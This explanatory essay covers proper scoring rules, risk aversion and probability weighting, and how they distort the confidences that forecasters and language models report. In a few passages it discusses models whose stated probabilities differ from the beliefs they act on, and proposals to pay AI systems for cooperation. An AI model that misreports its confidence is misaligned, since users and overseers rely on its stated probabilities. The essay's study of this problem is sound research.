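# Proper scoring rules, risk attitudes and honest confidence reports from AI models

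## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and for whom

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number, which can serve as a grade, a payment or a training signal. For example, a weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets one score if it rains and another if it stays dry. The rule is proper if stating the probability she really believes maximizes her expected score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives her a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the rules became a standard tool for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

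Developers of language models have adopted proper scoring rules because they want models to attach probabilities to their answers. A user who sees "60%" knows to check, and a hospital can choose the level below which a case goes to a doctor. The probability also helps developers diagnose faults. A medical agent that skips its follow-up questions may be overconfident about the disease, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trustworthy stated probability would let a developer tell which. But a proper scoring rule guarantees honest reports only from a forecaster who cares about nothing except the expected score.

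### Beliefs, reports and scores

A forecaster's belief, p, is the probability it holds, and its report, r, is the probability it states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that language models, even weaker ones, behave as if they had degrees of belief, since their choices shift systematically with some underlying estimate, though they need not store that estimate as a probability. In what follows, a model's belief is the probability it acts on, which may differ from the one it reports.

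The quadratic score of a report r is 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score in 1950, though as an error to minimise. A report of 0.75 earns 0.9375 if the event happens and 0.4375 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened, so the same report earns ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29 or ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The quadratic score never falls below zero, while the logarithmic score is minus infinity if a forecaster rules out something that then happens.

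The quadratic score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. A forecaster with belief p who reports r expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − [p − 2pr + r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and reduces the expected score otherwise. A report that differs from one's belief by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01, and a difference of 0.2 lowers it by 0.04. The expected logarithmic score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, and the curve bends downward throughout, so that point is the maximum.

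Plausible formulas often fail this test. Suppose the score were 1 − |r − x|, or one minus the distance between the report and the outcome. A forecaster with belief 0.6 would expect a score of 0.52 if she reported 0.6, but a score of 0.6 if she reported 1, so she would claim certainty.

The statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 what all proper rules have in common. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who holds p and reports it. A rule is proper, some technicalities about infinite scores aside, exactly when G is convex (it curves upward, like a bowl) and the scores are

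S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens, and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not,

where G′ is the slope of G. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a picture. Draw the tangent to the curve at the report r. Its height at the right edge, where the probability is 1, is the score if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the score if it does not. A forecaster who holds p and reports r therefore expects the height of that tangent at p. Tangents to a bowl never rise above it, so the best she can do is to reach the curve itself, and reporting p does that. For the quadratic score G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. Any other convex curve gives another proper rule, so there are infinitely many of them.

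### Agents that care about risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of money. The agent maximises the expected value of this function. An agent whose utility for w dollars is √w values $100 at 10 and $25 at 5. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the agent finds the toss as good as a certain $25, which is called the toss's certainty equivalent. For a risk-neutral agent, whose utility function is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is the average payoff, $50.

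A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff because its utility is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A risk-seeking agent has convex utility and values a gamble at more than its average payoff. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, illustrates risk aversion with an AI that prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, which is worth $50 on average.

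The square-root agent becomes less risk-averse as its wealth grows. With $1,000 in the bank, it values the same coin toss at about $49.40. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) values a gamble the same at any level of wealth. Its utility is −exp(−αw), where w is wealth, and its certainty equivalent for a random payment Z is −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αZ)], where E is the average over outcomes. At α = 0.01 per dollar, the toss for $100 is worth about $38 to this agent.

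How much a given α affects an agent's choices depends on the stakes. In an example from Forethought, an agent with α = 0.000001 is nearly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it is almost risk neutral at these stakes. Yet by the formula above, the same agent would accept about $693,000 in place of a 50% chance of $10 million. Multiplying α by the scale of the scoring rule gives a more convenient measure, θ. For example, an agent with α = 0.01 has θ = 1 under a rule that pays up to $100. An agent is risk neutral when θ = 0 and risk seeking when θ is negative.

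Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, illustrate how risk aversion affects reports under the quadratic score. An investor pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − x)²] for a forecast r of the probability that a project will succeed, where x is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the probability is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. The analyst can therefore avoid all the risk by giving up 6.25 in expected payment, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer to do so. With CARA utility and α = 0.01, the truthful report is worth as much to the analyst as a certain payment of 78.7, so the analyst still prefers it to reporting 0.5. At α = 0.03, it is worth only 72.9, so the analyst prefers to report 0.5.

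A smaller lie lowers the average payment even less. A report of 0.7 pays 91 or 51, with an average of 81. That is a quarter of a unit less than the truthful report pays on average, but it narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes from 50 to 40. Even the analyst with α = 0.01, who would never go as far as reporting 0.5, prefers reporting 0.7 to telling the truth.

There is no mistake in the proof. The analyst is simply maximising something other than the expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery mention that Bayesian statisticians often call scores "utilities", and for a score that really is a utility the theorem holds whatever the agent thinks of money. It fails when the score comes in dollars, points or anything else whose value to the agent is not a straight line. (An investor who knew the analyst's utility function could rebuild the rule around it.)

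### What a score is to a language model

An analyst is paid the score in money. In work on language models, the same formula may be used as a training reward, stated in a prompt, or promised as a payment, and calling the model "risk neutral" means something different in each case.

In training, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the standard set-up for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a set of questions, each answer earns a reward, and training aims to raise the average. When the reward depends only on correctness, a wrong answer at 99% confidence is penalised no more than a wrong answer at 40%, so, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains, training does not specifically discourage confident errors. As a remedy, Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the model state a confidence next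 to its answer and that the reward include a proper score for that confidence. The model need not want reward or even know about it, because risk neutrality here is a property of the algorithm. It depends on whether the algorithm's updates move towards the highest average reward or whether some step in them favours or punishes spread.

A score announced in a prompt is only text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (printed as 2 in the preprint). If a model believes its answer is correct with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero exactly when p is above 0.75. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) puts a similar penalty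 in the system prompt and also asks for a numerical confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes several wordings of the same threshold, some of which give points for abstaining. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), the announced score was a fictional currency that models could bet. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time and tiny bets much less often, so the size of a bet carried information about confidence.

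No one actually awards the model these points. A model with belief 0.8 that says "I don't know" under the 0.75 rule behaves like a risk-averse test taker, because it turns down an average gain of 0.2 points for a sure zero. But it may instead have misread the rule or copied the caution of the people who wrote its training text. Announcing a rule may also have no effect. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a diagnosis, once plainly and once with a statement that squared error would decide the score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the reports moved about as much as they did between repeated runs of the plain prompt, while those of the smaller Llama 4 Scout moved substantially more. The result for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 fits two explanations equally well: they were already reporting their beliefs, or a statement about squared error does not influence their reports.

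A model comes closest to the analyst's situation when someone promises it money or computing time based on its score and intends to deliver. Forethought proposes paying AI systems for their cooperation and, for safety, training them to be risk averse in such resources. An AI trained this way would face the analyst's temptation whenever the quadratic rule determined its pay. Here, risk neutrality is a matter of how the model values different amounts of these resources, if it values them at all. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, notes that all such deals assume an AI that wants money or whatever else is on offer. Yamin and colleagues consider any specific utility function for a language model hard to justify, and credible incentives hard to arrange in a simulation.

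The answers can differ. A training algorithm could maximise the average reward and still produce a model that, when real money is at stake, chooses a guaranteed payoff over a gamble that pays more on average.

### Honest and calibrated reports

A report is honest if it matches the model's belief, r = p. A model's reports are calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. Most users need calibration, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) treats it as the condition for a stated confidence to be useful. Some machine-learning papers also call calibration honesty. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for instance, describes honesty as agreement between a model's confidence and its actual ability, measured by how often it is right.

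A report can easily be honest or calibrated without being both. If a model acts on a probability of 0.9 but is right 70% of the time, reporting 90% is honest but badly calibrated. Reporting 70% would be calibrated but would misstate the probability it acts on. Yamin and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs and that a model can state probabilities that do not govern its decisions, for example because fine-tuning has distorted what it says.

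A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual case. Suppose she rightly believes that half of a set of events have a 90% chance and the other half 10%. If she says 50% every time, her reports are perfectly calibrated in the long run but useless for telling the events apart. The quadratic score is higher for truthful reports, averaging 0.91 against 0.75 for the constant 50%. The usual measures of calibration error do not distinguish the two, and on a finite sample they can even favour the constant. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the base rate does at least as well as truth-telling on all the earlier measures, and often strictly better. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) adds that a forecaster can lower the most common of them, the expected calibration error, by fitting new predictions to her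 past record.

A proper score's guarantee depends on which probabilities are used to average it. The proof above uses the forecaster's own p, so paying her by the score encourages her to report her belief honestly, even if that belief is inaccurate. Training averages the score over actual outcomes, so it encourages calibration, because the report that scores highest is the rate at which answers of that kind turn out to be correct.

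Risk aversion makes it harder to tell from outside whether a model's belief is miscalibrated or its report differs from its belief. Suppose the answers a model marks 70% are correct 80% of the time. The model may believe 70% and be underconfident, or it may believe 80% and report a number closer to 50% to reduce its risk. The record of correct and incorrect answers would look the same in both cases.

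## How risk attitudes shift the reported probability

Under the usual scoring rules, risk aversion moves a forecaster's report towards 0.5, and risk seeking moves it towards 0 or 1. The size of the shift depends on the utility function, the rule and the amount of money involved, and in the common cases it can be calculated exactly with one equation.

### The best report under any utility function

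Suppose a scoring rule pays S(r, 1) if the event happens and S(r, 0) if it does not. A forecaster with belief p and utility function u chooses the report r that maximises

p u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − p) u(S(r, 0)).

At the best report, a tiny change in r neither raises nor lowers this sum. Savage's formula tells us what such a change does to the payments: raising r increases S(r, 1) at the rate (1 − r)G″(r) and reduces S(r, 0) at the rate rG″(r), where G″ is the curvature of G. Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling G″ leaves

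r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(S(r, 1))/u′(S(r, 0))],

where u′ is marginal utility, the value to the forecaster of one more dollar. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive this condition for every proper rule on a yes-or-no event.

The left side is the odds the forecaster reports, and the first factor on the right is the odds she believes. A risk-neutral forecaster values an extra dollar the same whether or not the event happens, so the last factor is 1 and she reports her belief. A risk-averse forecaster values an extra dollar less when she already receives a lot. If she thinks the event is likely, an honest report pays her more if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the last factor is below 1 and she reports lower odds than she believes.

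Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability strictly between her belief and 0.5, unless she is certain or believes exactly 0.5. Under mild smoothness conditions, this holds for every strictly proper rule that treats the event and its opposite alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic rules do. A forecaster who is more risk averse at every level of wealth reports a probability even closer to 0.5. Armantier and Treich note that risk-seeking forecasters report probabilities further from 0.5 than their beliefs.

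Even slight risk aversion changes the forecaster's report. As in the analyst's case, a small lie lowers her expected score very little and still reduces her risk, so she keeps moving her report until the next step would lower her expected score by as much as the reduction in risk is worth to her.

In betting terms, the equation means that the forecaster reports the odds at which she would refuse any small further bet on either side, given the payments she already stands to receive under the rule. Prices in financial markets combine probability with marginal utility in the same way, so a price of 68 cents for a claim that pays a dollar if an event happens need not mean that traders think the event has a 68% chance.

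### Constant absolute risk aversion

Under CARA utility, marginal utility is proportional to exp(−αw). Taking logarithms of both sides of the condition then gives

logit r + θ[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)] = logit p,

where logit p stands for the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and the scores are in units of the rule's scale. For the quadratic score the difference in brackets is r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1, so

logit r + θ(2r − 1) = logit p.

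This equation has no closed-form solution for r, but it can be solved by computer or with a little trial and error. With belief 0.75 and θ = 1, the right side is ln 3 ≈ 1.099, and r ≈ 0.678 makes the left side approximately equal to it (0.743 + 0.355). These values describe Liu and Saona's analyst with α = 0.01 and payments of up to 100, whose best report is about 0.68. Compared with reporting 0.75, this lowers the expected payment by about half a unit and narrows the gap between the good and bad payments from 50 to about 36. The analyst with α = 0.03, who would rather report 0.5 than the truth, does better than either by reporting 0.61.

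The logarithmic score has a tidier solution. The difference between its two payments is ln r − ln(1 − r), which is logit r itself, so the equation becomes

logit r = logit p/(1 + θ).

At θ = 1, the forecaster's reported odds are the square root of the odds she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.9, her odds are 9 to 1, so she reports odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

| Belief | Quadratic, θ = −1 | Quadratic, θ = 1 | Quadratic, θ = 2 | Logarithmic, θ = 1 | Logarithmic, θ = 2 |
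|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Beliefs below 0.5 give the mirror image, so a forecaster who reports 0.75 as 0.68 also reports 0.25 as 0.32. (The logarithmic score looks worse at the same θ partly because it is steeper, so that a unit of its scale puts more at risk.)

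Under strong risk seeking, the equation for the quadratic score can have more than one solution. Its left side is the sum of logit r, which has a slope of at least 4 in r, and θ(2r − 1), which has a slope of 2θ. When θ is at least −2, the left side rises throughout and each belief has exactly one solution. When θ is below −2, the left side falls around r = 0.5 and moderate beliefs have three solutions. At θ = −3, a forecaster who believes exactly 0.5 finds reports of 0.07 and 0.93 equally good, and she never reports a value between them, whatever her belief.

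Under the logarithmic score, the breakdown occurs sooner, at θ = −1. A score of ln r then gives the forecaster a utility of r, so she behaves as if the score were 1 − |r − x|, the improper formula from the previous section, and claims certainty in whichever outcome she thinks more likely.

Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, describe the CARA report in a way that covers any finite number of outcomes. The forecaster reports the distribution r that minimises

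θG(r) + KL(r‖p),

where KL(r‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over outcomes of rᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ). It is zero if the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. G is lowest at the report that pays the same whatever happens. The forecaster thus compromises between her belief and the riskless report, and θ determines how far she goes. As θ grows without limit, she ends up at the riskless report and her statement carries no information about what she believes.

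Their main theorem is much more general. It shows that an agent has a single best report under any continuous, strictly proper rule if the agent likes more money, has continuous preferences and never dislikes averaging two payment schemes it finds equally good. The agent need not have one probability in mind. For example, an agent might consider anything from 0.6 to 0.8 possible and judge each report by its worst expected payment over that range. It would then report the probability in the range at which G is lowest, which is 0.6 under the quadratic score. If the range included 0.5, it would report 0.5. Chambers and colleagues also show that, for this wider class of agents, more aversion to uncertainty does not always move the report further from the belief.

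### The same curve as temperature scaling

Dividing log-odds by a constant is called temperature scaling in machine learning, where it is commonly used to correct overconfident classifiers. The developer chooses the constant, called the temperature, so that the model's probabilities fit a set of held-out examples as well as possible. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. A CARA forecaster facing the logarithmic score reports her beliefs scaled in the same way, with a temperature of 1 + θ.

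Risk aversion and underconfidence can produce the same report at every probability, so no amount of data on reports and outcomes can separate them. If events happen 90% of the time when a model reports 75%, the cause may be risk aversion with θ = 1, or the log-odds of its beliefs may be half as large as they should be. Changing the scale of the payments would help, because doubling it doubles θ but does not change an honest report.

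Risk aversion can also hide overconfidence. Suppose events happen 75% of the time when the model reports 75%. Its reports are calibrated, but its actual credence may be 90%. In that case its overconfidence and risk aversion cancel out, and removing the risk aversion would make calibration worse.

Under the quadratic score, the distortion takes a different form. The gap between logit p and logit r is θ(2r − 1), which never exceeds θ in size, whereas temperature scaling widens the gap without limit as beliefs approach 0 or 1. So in principle, many reports near the extremes could distinguish a CARA forecaster from one whose beliefs need a temperature correction. But we would need to know that any underconfidence takes the temperature form, and there is no particular reason why it should.

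### The rule that distorts least

Chambers and colleagues look for the rule that least distorts the reports of a CARA forecaster. A rule that pays almost nothing makes her almost honest, but it also gives her hardly any reason to be accurate. They therefore require that a risk-neutral forecaster who misreports by a small amount ε lose at least Lε² on average, for some fixed L. Among differentiable rules that meet this requirement, the quadratic rule K − L(r − x)², where K is any constant, is the only one that minimizes the CARA forecaster's worst-case misreport, measured by dividing the larger of her believed and reported odds by the smaller.

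For any proper rule, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) equals G′(r), so the CARA equation makes the logarithm of the odds ratio equal to α|G′(r)|. The floor requires G″ to be at least 2L everywhere, so G′ must rise by at least 2L between r = 0 and r = 1, and |G′| must therefore reach at least L at one end or the other. It never exceeds L only when G′ is a straight line from −L to L, which gives the quadratic rule. The worst odds ratio under that rule is exp(αL), or about 2.7 at θ = 1.

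Among rules that treat the event and its opposite alike, the same argument makes the quadratic rule best at every belief, because this symmetry makes G′ zero at r = 0.5. The advantage is mostly at extreme beliefs. The logarithmic score, when halved, meets the same floor as the ordinary quadratic score. At θ = 1, a forecaster with belief 0.75 reports 0.678 under the quadratic score and 0.675 under the halved logarithmic score, a negligible difference. With belief 0.99, she reports 0.975 under the quadratic score and 0.955 under the halved logarithmic score, so her odds of 99 to 1 become 38 to 1 and 21 to 1 respectively.

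No single rule removes the problem for all forecasters. Liu and Saona prove that if honest reporting is optimal at every degree of risk aversion, payments can depend only on which side of 0.5 the report falls, apart from some freedom in the payments for reports of exactly 0 and 1. Under such a rule, the investor learns only which outcome the analyst thinks more likely.

The distortion may be negligible in practice when payments are small. Chambers and colleagues give the example of an experiment that pays up to $10 to someone with α = 0.01 per dollar, which they consider a conservative estimate because most studies find 0.001 or less. In this case θ = 0.1, and the reported probability differs from the person's belief by at most about 10% of that belief. The relative error is that large only for tiny probabilities, and the absolute error never exceeds about 0.01.

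### Answering or abstaining

A risk attitude can change what a model does even if the model never states a probability. Take the test rule from the previous section with a threshold of 0.75, under which a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses three. A CARA test taker answers if the gamble has a certainty equivalent above zero, the score for "I don't know", which means

p exp(−θ) + (1 − p) exp(3θ) < 1.

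Here θ is the risk aversion per point. Solving for p gives the belief above which the agent answers:

p > [exp(3θ) − 1]/[exp(3θ) − exp(−θ)].

At θ = 0.5 the right side is 3.482/3.875, or about 0.90. It is 0.79 at θ = 0.1 and 0.97 at θ = 1. A risk seeker with θ = −0.5 answers whenever its confidence is above 0.54, so it will often guess on questions where the test's designers wanted it to abstain.

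Strict tests magnify the effect because their penalties are larger. If the announced threshold is 0.5, the penalty for a mistake is one point, and an agent with θ = 0.5 answers only when its belief is at least 0.62. If the announced threshold is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and the same agent needs a belief of at least 0.996, so it would leave nearly every question blank.

### More than two outcomes

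Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that when a question has more than two possible answers, risk aversion compresses the ratios between the reported probabilities. The forecaster keeps the outcomes in the same order of likelihood but reports their probabilities as closer together. An individual probability can still move past the equal share and away from it. In their example, a forecaster with beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 and CARA utility with θ = 1 faces the logarithmic score. She reports the first outcome as 0.347, which is above one third.

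With two outcomes, a higher belief always produces a higher report, so a decision maker can still rank cases correctly. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that this does not always hold with three or more outcomes. Suppose an investor earns money only if a project succeeds. For one project, a forecaster with θ = 1 believes the probabilities of success, delay and cancellation are 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. Under the logarithmic score, she reports success as 0.42 because the two moderately likely alternatives both gain weight. For another project, she believes the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and reports success as 0.47. The investor therefore picks the second project, although the forecaster thinks the first is more likely to succeed.

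### Probability weighting

An agent can depart from risk neutrality through the way it weights probabilities, as well as through curved utility. In experiments, people often choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Rank-dependent utility is the standard theory of this behaviour. For a gamble with two outcomes, it replaces the probability p of the better outcome with a decision weight w(p) and gives the worse outcome the remaining weight, 1 − w(p). The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1.

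Suppose that a forecaster has linear utility and w(p) = p². She is a pessimist, who gives a good outcome with an even chance a weight of only a quarter. If she reports more than 0.5, the quadratic rule pays her more when the event happens, so she values the report at

w(p)S(r, 1) + [1 − w(p)]S(r, 0).

This is the expected score of someone with belief w(p) = p². Because the rule is proper, the best report in this range is p², provided that p² is above 0.5. If she reports less than 0.5, she scores higher if the event does not happen. By the same reasoning, the best report is 1 − (1 − p)², provided that this is below 0.5. She therefore reports a belief of 0.9 as 0.81, 0.75 as 0.56, and 0.2 as 0.36.

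For beliefs between 0.29 and 0.71, neither condition holds. Any step away from 0.5 creates a better and a worse outcome, and the forecaster gives too little weight to the better one, whichever it is. She therefore reports exactly 0.5 for every belief in that range, and nobody can recover the belief from the report. Curved utility moves reports closer together, but different beliefs still produce different reports. In *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) point out that experimenters commonly find a large share of reports at exactly 0.5. They think it implausible that so many people hold that belief.

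By contrast, an optimist with w(p) = √p never reports a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. When her belief is 0.5, she is indifferent between reporting 0.29 and 0.71.

The flat stretch appears even without an extreme choice of w. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated a weighting function from people's choices. With that function and linear utility, everyone with a belief between about 0.35 and 0.65 would report 0.5.

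Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, concludes that if the experimenter knows the forecaster's utility function and adjusts the payments to cancel its curvature, the forecaster reports her decision weights instead of her beliefs. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 reports 0.607. If the experimenter subtracts a constant so that all the scores are losses, she reports 0.743, because people weight probabilities differently for losses. Subtracting a constant would not change the report of a risk-neutral forecaster or one with CARA utility. Carvalho also tries a rival theory of choice, under which the report is 0.569. Correcting a report therefore requires knowing which theory describes the forecaster and how risk-averse she is.

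Paying less can make a forecaster with curved utility report more honestly, but it does not reduce the distortion from probability weighting. If a forecaster weights probabilities but has linear utility, multiplying all payments by ten leaves the best report unchanged.

### The size of the payment

For a CARA forecaster, smaller payments always distort the report less, because θ shrinks along with the payments. For other kinds of utility, smaller payments may not reduce the distortion. Two papers, one by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller and the other by Armantier and Treich, prove that the effect depends on relative risk aversion, −wu″(w)/u′(w), which measures how much an agent dislikes gambling a given share of its money. Larger payments distort the report more if relative risk aversion rises with income, and less if it falls.

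The square-root agent from the previous section has constant relative risk aversion. If it owns nothing else, it reports a belief of 0.75 as 0.69 under the quadratic rule, whether the rule pays up to a dollar or up to a million. If it has $1,000 in savings and the rule pays up to $100, it reports 0.746. As payments shrink towards zero, the reports of any forecaster with some wealth and smooth utility approach its true beliefs, but Armantier and Treich warn that for some utility functions the distortion grows before it shrinks.

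Paying a flat fee on top of the score also reduces the distortion for forecasters who become less risk averse as they become richer, but it has no effect under CARA.

### Outside stakes

So far the forecaster's income has depended on the event only through the score. Often it depends on the event in other ways too. An employee who predicts whether a product will ship on time may lose a bonus if it does not. If the forecaster receives an extra amount Δ when the event happens, the first-order condition keeps its form, with S(r, 1) + Δ in place of S(r, 1). (It also keeps its form if the event itself, and not a payment, changes what a dollar is worth to her.) Under CARA and the quadratic score, with Δ in units of the rule's scale,

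logit r + θ(2r − 1 + Δ) = logit p.

With θ = 1, a forecaster with belief 0.75 reports 0.68 if she has no stake in the event. If she gains a unit when the event happens (Δ = 1), she reports about 0.52. If she instead loses a unit (Δ = −1), she reports 0.81, which is above her belief. She uses the scoring rule as insurance, shifting her report to raise her payment in the outcome that leaves her poorer. A risk-neutral forecaster doesn't need insurance, so she reports 0.75 in all three cases.

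The training reward that Damani and colleagues proposed gives the model a stake in its answer being correct, because it adds a point for a correct answer to the score for the model's stated confidence. If the model were risk averse about the total reward, it would understate its confidence by more than the confidence score alone would lead it to.

Market scoring rules, which some companies use to pool their employees' forecasts, create a stake for everyone. Each forecaster receives a proper score for her own prediction and pays the previous forecaster's score. Her stake is therefore the reverse of the previous forecaster's payments, and under CARA and the quadratic score her best report satisfies

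logit r + 2θ(r − r₀) = logit p,

where r₀ is the previous report. Repeating r₀ leaves her with no risk at all, so risk aversion pulls her towards it. With θ = 1, belief 0.75 and a previous report of 0.9, she reports 0.79. The pull towards 0.5 in the simpler cases is likewise a pull towards the report that carries no risk.

A forecaster who can also bet on the event may give a report that does not depend on her belief. Suppose she can stake any amount up to some limit, winning k dollars per dollar staked if the event happens and losing the stake if it does not. If her optimal stake is between zero and the limit, then p k u′ when the event happens equals (1 − p) u′ when it does not. Substituting this into the first-order condition for the report gives r/(1 − r) = 1/k, or r = 1/(1 + k), which is the break-even probability of the bet. For example, with θ = 1 and an even-money bet of up to half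 a unit, she reports 0.5 for every belief from 0.5 to 0.73.

### What people did with real money

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in 2009. Each student faced 30 events about the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3% and 90%. For each event, the student picked one of 149 pairs of payments computed from the quadratic rule. The maximum payment in the control group was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Another group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. One group received a flat fee and chose among hypothetical payments.

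The researchers fitted a curve to the reports and measured its slope where it crosses the line of honest reporting. A slope of 1 there means no compression. For the simplest events, the slope was 0.74 in the control group and 0.29 with tenfold pay, so higher pay made reports much less truthful. With hypothetical pay it was 0.90, but the reports were noisier. Over ten events, students with hypothetical pay put neighbouring events in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the control group.

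As a rough check, the CARA equation implies a slope of 1/(1 + θ/2) at a probability of 0.5, so the control group's slope of 0.74 corresponds to θ ≈ 0.7. Tenfold pay should then give θ ≈ 7 and a slope of 0.22. The measured slope was 0.29, which corresponds to θ ≈ 5. Constant relative risk aversion would have left the slope at 0.74, so the students were closer to constant absolute risk aversion. Probability weighting with linear utility would also have left the slope at 0.74, so weighting alone cannot explain the results.

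A θ of 0.7 at a maximum of $9 means α ≈ 0.08 per dollar. That is eight times the value Chambers and colleagues call conservative, so their bound would not have applied to these students. Nine dollars was roughly a tenth of a month's starting salary, which probably explains part of the difference.

Some of the compression had nothing to do with money. When the same probabilities came from the sum of the two dice, which made them harder to work out, the control group's slope fell from 0.74 to 0.49. Risk aversion over payments cannot explain the drop, because the payments and the true probabilities were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that people dislike complicated probabilities because they treat them as if they were unknown. The students may also have been unsure of their arithmetic and stayed near the middle. Either way, a correction for risk attitude measured on easy questions would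 be wrong for hard ones. This is a problem for the procedure in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), in which the experimenter measures each person's distortion on known probabilities and then undoes it.

Outside stakes moved reports in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. A bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happened should have moved the crossing point from 0.5 to 0.25 for any risk-averse student, and a bonus of 8,000 should have pushed every report below the true probability. The crossing points were 0.48 without a bonus, 0.43 with the small one and 0.39 with the large one. In the betting groups, a bet that returned four times the stake should have moved the crossing point to 0.25, but it moved only to 0.40. These students bet some money on unlikely events and held some back on likely ones, whereas the theory predicts that they would bet nothing or everything. They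 did use the scoring rule to insure their bets, reporting lower probabilities than the control group for the events they had bet the most on.

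## Training a model with a scoring rule as its reward

The students in Burkina Faso knew how the rule would pay them and chose their reports accordingly. During a language model's training, an algorithm instead uses the score to update the model's weights. Any transformation the algorithm applies to the score before the update serves as the utility function.

### From a score to an update

The training program starts with a question whose answer it can check. The model writes some reasoning, an answer and a confidence, say 70%. The program compares the answer with the stored solution and computes the score, which under the quadratic rule is 0.91 if the answer is right and 0.51 if it is wrong. It repeats this several times with the same question, because the model generates its words partly at random and may give a confidence of 90% on the next attempt. The program then subtracts a baseline,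 often the average score of all the attempts, from each response's score to get its "advantage". It makes the words of responses with a positive advantage a little more likely and the words of those with a negative advantage a little less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to supply the correct confidence for any question. One right answer is little evidence of whether 70% was a good report. But the model gives similar reports on thousands of similar questions, and together the training updates push those reports towards the fraction of such answers that are right.

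In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the logarithmic score. The model first answered a trivia question, then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treated the answer as fixed, so the updates changed only the confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, fell from 0.35 to 0.02. Accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

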